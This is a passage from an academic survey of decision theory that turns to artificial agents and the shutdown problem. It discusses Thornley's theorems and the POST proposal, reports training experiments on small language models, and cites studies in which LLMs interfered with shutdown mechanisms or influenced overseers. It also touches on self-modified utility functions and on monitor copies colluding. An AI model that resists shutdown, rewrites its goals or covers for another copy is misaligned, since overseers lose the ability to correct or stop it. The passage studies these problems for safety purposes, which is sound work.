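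Spencer supports his order of preference with a simulation of 15,000 random problems. With CDT's average score set at 1, EDT averaged 0.9642, and three intermediate versions scored between the two. The scores are causal expected values, which CDT maximizes, so no theory could have scored higher than CDT, and the result gives defenders of EDT no reason to prefer it.

His case for pluralism is stronger for people with limited powers of reasoning. A firefighter has worked out the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors but has lost the note. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which of them scored 10. She should take the middle door, although she is certain it does not maximise expected value.

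In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales combines the theories differently, treating "permissible" as an indeterminate notion that EDT and CDT make precise in two ways. It is then indeterminate whether one-boxing is permissible in Newcomb's problem. That may describe the dispute fairly, but it doesn't tell someone facing the problem what to choose. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales (2017) acknowledges that it is unclear what guidance such a verdict gives, and offers two accounts of when indeterminately permissible options are worth choosing.

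### The tickle defence

Another response is to keep the standard theories and question whether a rational chooser can face the problems on which they disagree. In the earlier example, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, someone who notices the craving already has the evidence of cancer that smoking would otherwise provide. If 90% of people with the craving get cancer whether or not they smoke, EDT assigns smoking a value of 1 − 90 = −89 and refraining a value of −90, so it ranks smoking higher, as CDT does.

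The craving is a "tickle", a signal that screens off the act from the state, so that once the chooser knows about the craving, the act provides no further evidence about the state. Ellery Eells argued that rational people always have such a signal, because a common cause can influence a rational choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires. A chooser who knows those beliefs and desires, T, should therefore find that P(K | A and T) = P(K | T) for every state K. Philosophers call T a metatickle.

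David Lewis granted that this rules out Newcomb problems for fully rational people, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger (2023) replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that one can compare the best versions of two theories without asking how well ordinary people could follow them.

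### Huttegger's reconciliation

Skyrms raised a harder problem, about how the chooser acquires this self-knowledge. Let x be the probability of the million given one-boxing, and y its probability given two-boxing. EDT favours one box when $1,000,000 × (x − y) exceeds $1,000, so the gap x − y must be greater than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that this gap closes as the chooser becomes certain of either option. A chooser who starts out undecided leans towards one box, which narrows the gap. When it reaches 0.001, the options tie and deliberation stops, with the chooser almost sure of one-boxing. Only a chooser who starts out nearly certain of two-boxing ends up two-boxing.

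Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the gap keeps closing throughout deliberation, whatever the option probabilities are and even if the options tie, because a remaining correlation means that the chooser still has something to learn. Once the gap is below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and the chooser starts moving toward it. Every path ends in two-boxing, as CDT recommends.

Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not close the gap if the predictor knows something about how the chooser decides that the chooser can't discover by reflection. Huttegger describes such choosers as lacking integrity, meaning they don't expect their choice to depend only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they accept.

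That exception is large, because the gap has to become very small before EDT and CDT agree. Suppose that after all their reflection, the chooser still gives the million a probability of 0.505 if they take one box and 0.495 if they take both. By EDT's calculation, one-boxing is then worth $505,000 and two-boxing $496,000, so the two theories still disagree even if the predictor has only a slight advantage in understanding the chooser.

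### Khan's result for unstable problems

Khan proves that Huttegger's method is much less dependable in problems like Death in Damascus. Let x now be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays in Damascus, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller flees there. If survival is worth 10 and the journey reduces utility by 1, EDT values staying at 10x and fleeing at 9 − 10y. It therefore favours staying when x + y > 0.9, favours fleeing when x + y < 0.9, and is indifferent when x + y = 0.9.

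In Newcomb's problem, everything turns on the difference between the two probabilities, which any process of screening off reduces. In Death in Damascus everything turns on their sum, and different processes do different things to it. If Death is 99% reliable, x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99:

| How the traveller removes the correlation | Final probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
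|---|---|---|---|
| Moves both probabilities to the average | 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Raises x to match y | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Lowers y to match x | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |

Khan considers averaging the most plausible, because both starting figures reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves priority. Averaging leaves the sum unchanged, so EDT's advice depends only on the starting probabilities and deliberation makes no difference to it. Here the evidentialist traveller becomes certain of staying, while a causalist who deliberates to equilibrium remains undecided, with a probability of about 0.449 for fleeing. The evidentialist could reach that figure only by departing from averaging and adjusting the various probabilities at exactly the right relative speeds, which Khan thinks looks forced. The proof covers a wide class of unstable problems with two options and two states.

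The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huttegger, because Khan's causalist still treats Death as 99% reliable while the evidentialist reasons the correlation away. If both reasoned it away by averaging, they would both give Aleppo a probability of 0.5 and stay. But they would agree only because they had both given up the belief that made the problem hard, namely that Death could foresee their choice.

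### Whether a theory has to cover everything

Briggs uses the tickle defence to suggest that decision theory may not need a fully general rule. If the states are independent of the options once choosers know their own beliefs and desires, all their future selves cast the same votes. EDT and CDT then agree, the option with the highest expected value is ratifiable, and Pareto and Self-Sovereignty don't conflict. The advice is also stable and respects the sure-thing principle, so the conflict in Gallow's theorem doesn't arise. A theory limited to these problems could therefore satisfy conditions that no general theory can.

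Spencer disagrees with Briggs about what the theorem shows. He holds that every problem has a determinate answer and that both of Briggs's conditions are false. The case of the two hands counts against Pareto, because every future self would rather use the right hand. He offers Three Shells as a counterexample to Self-Sovereignty. Shell A holds $5 if a reliable predictor forecast A, and nothing otherwise. Shells B and C are empty if the forecast was A. If the forecast was B or C, the forecast shell holds $9 and the other of those two holds $10. Spencer thinks a chooser confident of taking A should take it, while one who is not should take B or C. If B and C are equally likely, A has the highest causal expected value when the chooser's probability of taking A exceeds about 66%. The future selves' ballots are the same above and below that threshold, so Self-Sovereignty would forbid the change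 in advice. Someone who wants stable advice will instead see the change as a fault in Spencer's theory.

Briggs's suggestion is reasonable for most everyday decisions, where nobody is predicting the chooser and self-knowledge removes any misleading correlation. It is less useful to someone facing the Adversarial Offer, where a predictor only slightly better than chance can exploit a follower of CDT. That person has to choose even if no theory covers their case, because walking away is one of the options.

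Also, some of the theorems still hold under the restriction. Arrow's and Milnor's involve no predictor, so self-knowledge does not help with them. In Elga's cases, the past and the laws of nature together entail what the chooser will do, and no fact about the chooser's motives can screen off an entailment.

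## Which conditions matter for artificial agents

Decision problems that involve predictors are less far-fetched for computer programs than for people, because others can run copies of a program. A developer can also repeat the same test thousands of times, and some programs can alter their own code.

A designer may also want an artificial agent to violate a condition that a perfectly rational agent would satisfy, if violating it makes the agent safer. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) uses the name "constructive decision theory" for the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way.

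### The exploitation argument

One influential argument predicts how advanced AI will choose, whatever its designers intend:

1. Highly capable AI systems will avoid exploitation.
2. An agent can avoid exploitation only by choosing as if it maximised expected utility.
3. So highly capable AI systems will choose as if they maximised expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out an argument of this kind and concludes that it fails, but thinks the way it fails helps us model advanced AI.

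Thornley's forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the second premise. It argues that no theorem shows that an agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, although defenders of the premise often cite "coherence theorems" as showing this. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Their theorem assumes completeness, so it does not show that an agent with incomplete preferences loses anything. The money pump against cyclic preferences does not show this either, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without having cyclic preferences.

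An agent that maximises expected utility can still be exploited, since followers of causal decision theory (CDT) lose money in the Adversarial Offer. A designer who worries about exploitation therefore has to consider how the agent responds to predictors as well as whether its preferences are coherent. The risk is greater for software than for a single person, because a seller who finds a weakness in one copy can use it against all the others.

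### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent prefers a law job with a $1,000 signing bonus to the same job without the bonus. It has no preference between either of these and a job in music. It starts with an offer of the law job with the bonus, and someone proposes two trades:

1. Swap the law job with the bonus for the music job.
2. Swap the music job for the law job without the bonus.

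The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both and end up $1,000 worse off. If it decides each trade by tossing a fair coin, it accepts both a quarter of the time. Wentworth and Lorell conclude in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that gave up the law job with the bonus must refuse the law job without the bonus and keep the music job. This does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred the law job to the music job. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives theorems supporting the claim that agents with incomplete preferences need not play dominated strategies.

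The policy is a form of resolute choice. An agent that has turned down the bonus must keep the music job, while one that never had the bonus may take either job. Gustafsson considers it irrational for preferences to depend on the past in this way, and he holds in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that the problems with resolute choice become apparent once it is spelled out. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) replies that it matters little whether an artificial agent is irrational in this sense, so long as designers can train it to be resolute.

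That seems right for a designer, but the policy also requires memory. A program that restarts without a record of its earlier trades would treat the second offer as if it were the first and could lose the $1,000.

Incomplete preferences bring other conflicts. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory for agents with such preferences violates transitivity if it satisfies the Never Worse Principle, which forbids dispreferring an option that never does worse than the alternative. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that the independence axiom conflicts with Negative Dominance when preferences over a rich enough set of options are incomplete. Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. A designer who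 gives up completeness should therefore expect to give up another condition as well.

### Three theorems about shutdown

Thornley accepts that drawback because of the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the setting for Thornley's first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the probability of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The theorem makes six assumptions:

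- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on the menu.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account.
- It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.
- It is indifferent to moving probability between lotteries that it values equally.
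- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

The second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely avoid both. An agent's trajectory is its whole sequence of states and actions from start to shutdown. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts on either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 3, it must prefer a long one with 4 to the short one with 3. It can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, the agent is indifferent in at most 6 and has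 a preference in at least 30.

The third theorem concerns what an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 5 facts on Monday and 5 on Tuesday than 6 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday. Suppose it also prefers discovering 6 and then 2 to discovering 6 and then shutting down on Tuesday. Transitivity then implies that it prefers 5 and 5 to 6 and shutdown, so it is willing to give up a fact on Monday to avoid shutdown on Tuesday.

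Suppose instead that the agent prefers shutdown after 6 facts to discovering 6 facts and then 2. If it is patient enough to prefer 6 and 2 to 7 and 0, it is willing to give up a fact on Monday to bring about shutdown. An agent that is indifferent about shutdown here is willing to make either sacrifice. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up, but an agent with no patience would be of little use.

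A designer can look for an assumption of the theorems that the agent could violate. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a term to the agent's utility function that keeps it indifferent to the shutdown button. This makes its preferences depend on the menu of available options, and Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents can still be unsafe to shut down. Thornley doubts that designers could make an agent averse enough to tampering, because "tampering" is a complex concept and nobody can yet check what a trained system has learned. Thornley thinks completeness is a more promising assumption to violate, because the second and third theorems both depend on it.

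### An agent that does not care how long it runs

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Such an agent can prefer a short trajectory with 5 facts to a short one with 4, but it has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

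Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent never regards any trajectory length as impossible, so it chooses between lotteries that give every length some probability, and it can prefer one lottery to another. The argument relies on the idea that people who don't care which result they get won't give anything up to change the odds. If a spin of a wheel decides your flavour of ice cream and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The agent likewise won't give anything up to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

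In Thornley's example, an agent that cares about making paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Short trajectory | Long trajectory | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because for either trajectory length, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting.

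The moviegoer who refused to pay the extortionist reasoned the same way, wrongly, because paying made a broken windshield less likely. Thornley denies that the neutral agent makes this mistake. The moviegoer would rather pay $10 and have an intact windshield than pay nothing and have a broken one, but the agent has no corresponding preference for a long trajectory with 2 paperclips over a short one with 1.

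Neutrality conflicts with the usual two-way form of the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third lottery neither creates nor removes a preference between them. Let the third lottery, M, be an even chance of a short trajectory with 1 paperclip or a long one with 3. Option X gives a 90% chance of a short trajectory with 1 paperclip, and otherwise M. Option Y gives a 90% chance of a long trajectory with 2 paperclips, and otherwise M. On a short trajectory both yield 1 paperclip, but on a long one X yields 3 for certain and Y usually yields 2. A neutral agent therefore prefers X to Y. This violates the axiom because X and Y differ only in whether M is mixed with a short trajectory with 1 paperclip or a long one with 2, and the agent has no preference between those two trajectories.

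Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only when resisting has some downside for the agent. Thornley therefore assumes that it always does.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats incomplete preferences as necessary for safety, but handles shutdown differently, by making the shutdown instruction a separate part of each act and requiring preferences about shutdown and about the task to be independent of each other.

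### Experiments on shutdown

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to satisfy POST. Some of the agents moved around small grids, collecting coins of different values. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. The agent repeated the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier runs, and the reward fell if it kept choosing the same trajectory length. The reward for a coin was:

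λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect on a trajectory of the chosen length, and k is the number of lengths available. The current run is number i, the agent has already chosen this length n times, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the agent chose the short trajectory in its first two runs. On the third run, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.8 for another short trajectory and by 1.25 for a long one. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random.

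The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length). With two lengths, this is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. The agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and then faced new grids:

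| | Neutrality with ordinary reward | Neutrality with new reward | Usefulness with ordinary reward | Usefulness with new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |

The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds tests of two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. In these prompts, each model chose between a good and a bad result on a short or a long trajectory. The researchers then used 500 prompts of a new kind to test whether the models would give something up to delay shutdown.

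In one of these, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. If it does nothing, there is a 60% chance of early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of late shutdown with a score of 9, so its expected score is 6. It can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. The change raises its expected score to 6.5 but lowers its score whether shutdown is early or late. A neutral model would therefore not change the chances.

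| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on multiple-choice tasks | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training included no choices between lotteries, so these results give some support to Thornley's argument that POST leads to Neutrality. But a model that samples its answers would still give something up to delay shutdown in about a quarter to a third of cases, while Neutrality requires that it never do so.

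The control results were also mixed. Qwen favoured delaying shutdown when this improved its score for either shutdown time, and was close to indifferent when delay carried no penalty. Llama was reluctant to delay shutdown even when delay improved both scores, so it may have learned to avoid such options rather than to be neutral. In an earlier test on a smaller Llama model, training reduced the rate at which the model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

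### Whether the theorems identify the danger

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks Thornley's first theorem leaves out the most important case, where a human has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects human preferences may also care about obeying it. On this view, an agent can have complete preferences and still shut down when asked.

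This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict catastrophe, but it applies less to POST, which Thornley intends for agents that have failed to learn respect for human preferences.

Evidence from real models does not settle the dispute. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instruction. Thorstad notes that in a Google DeepMind follow-up, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of this behaviour. The study also did not test a case where continuing would do serious harm.

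Thorstad also objects that POST can make an agent less useful. In one of the grids Cullen and colleagues used, the best short trajectory collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one collects a coin worth 4. An agent that always takes the long trajectory gets 4, while a neutral agent averages 3, yet both receive the maximum usefulness score. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in deployment, where a neutral agent acts as if it could not affect the probability of each trajectory length, rather than choosing a length at random. Cullen and colleagues have not tested this yet.

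### What reinforcement learning converges to

Designers often train agents with rewards instead of writing a decision theory into them. In value-based reinforcement learning, a program estimates the average reward from each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied such learners in Newcomb-like environments, where rewards can depend on the learner's policy, which is the probability it gives to each action. They proved that the learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to an optimal one, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

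A repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the predictor can read the learner's probability q of taking one box, but cannot foresee the random draw that settles each choice. In each round, it puts the million in the opaque box with probability q. Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 × q on average, and taking both pays $1,000 more. The learner therefore shifts towards taking both, which drives q towards zero and leaves the learner with about $1,000 a round. If it had always taken one box, it would have received $1,000,000 a round.

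If the predictor instead foresees each individual choice with 90% reliability, one-boxing pays more on average, so the same learner learns to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which basic learners in a version of Newcomb's problem settled on the action with the highest expected utility. A designer therefore can't tell from the training algorithm alone whether an agent will choose as CDT or EDT recommends.

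Bell and colleagues also describe problems in which these learners do not converge. In Death in Damascus, for example, a learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate will go to one city, repeatedly meet Death there, lower its estimate for that city and switch to the other, where the same thing happens. Neither city is ratifiable, so the learner cannot settle on one. A short test of such a system could give a misleading picture of how it will behave later.

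### Copies, simulations and self-modification

CDT has particular trouble with copies because it treats a copy's choice as independent of the original's. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes this to CDT's causal map of the problem, which has no model of CDT's own decision function.

However, CDT can recommend one-boxing if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* considers a chooser who cannot tell whether they are the real chooser or a simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the real chooser to find the million. If they are real, it costs them $1,000. With equal chances of each, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

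A designer could use this result to defend CDT for programs that others can run, but the defense requires that the simulated program value the real one's winnings and that the predictor use a simulation. The paper maintains that very accurate prediction is conceivable only with simulation, but that is doubtful for a short program, because someone might prove what it will do without running it.

Self-recommendation matters in practice when a program can edit its own code. If CDT advises a person to replace CDT, they may be unable to change how they think, but a self-modifying program could carry out the advice. A developer who tests a program that follows CDT may therefore be testing a rule that the program will later replace.

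A program might also change its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might rewrite its utility function if others can partly observe that function, because doing so could help it cooperate, bargain, make threats or resist blackmail. This matters for Thornley's proposal, which fails if the agent gives itself a preference for longer trajectories. Thornley argues that money pumps give the agent no reason to complete its preferences, because it can avoid them by being resolute. But a resolute agent might still gain by changing its preferences to influence how others bargain with it, so the proposal needs a separate answer to this worry.

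### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. Some questions test capability and have uncontroversial answers, while others test attitudes on matters where decision theorists disagree. The researchers found that attitudes varied widely between models, and that more capable models tended to favour EDT. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

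*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. One attitude question asks what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. One capability question asks whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before playing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so only agreement above that level is a sign of similarity. According to the paper's subtitle, similarity signals "can induce cooperation".

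Under EDT, the similarity between two players might affect whether they should cooperate. Let m be the probability that both players make the same move. With the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between copied programs, cooperating has an expected value of 2m and defecting has an expected value of m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m, so EDT recommends cooperating when m exceeds 0.75. Two models' agreement on a set of questions does not directly give m, so a designer would have to test them in the game.

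Cooperation between similar models is not always desirable. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another does not want the monitor to overlook the other copy's misconduct.

### Different priorities

The authors who write about artificial agents worry about different dangers, and so give priority to different conditions:

| Authors | What they put first | Where they stand on other conditions |
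|---|---|---|
| Thornley; Cullen and colleagues | No willingness to pay to change when shutdown happens | Give up completeness; accept choices that depend on the past |
| Gustafsson; Wentworth and Lorell | Avoiding dominated sequences of choices | Count incomplete preferences as a fault |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | Not losing money to predictors | Count the losses against CDT |
| Yudkowsky and Soares; Soares and Fallenstein | Self-recommendation | Reject causal dominance |
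| Thorstad | Shutting down on request when catastrophe threatens, without losing performance | Doubts that safety requires giving up completeness |

Some of these priorities are compatible. For example, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump if it remembers what it has turned down. Others are harder to combine. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to refuse blackmail even when refusing leaves it worse off, but an agent with that disposition might treat an overseer's warning, "change your behaviour or we will shut you down", as a threat to resist. A designer who wants both properties needs the agent to distinguish an overseer from a blackmailer, and none of the conditions in the table requires this.
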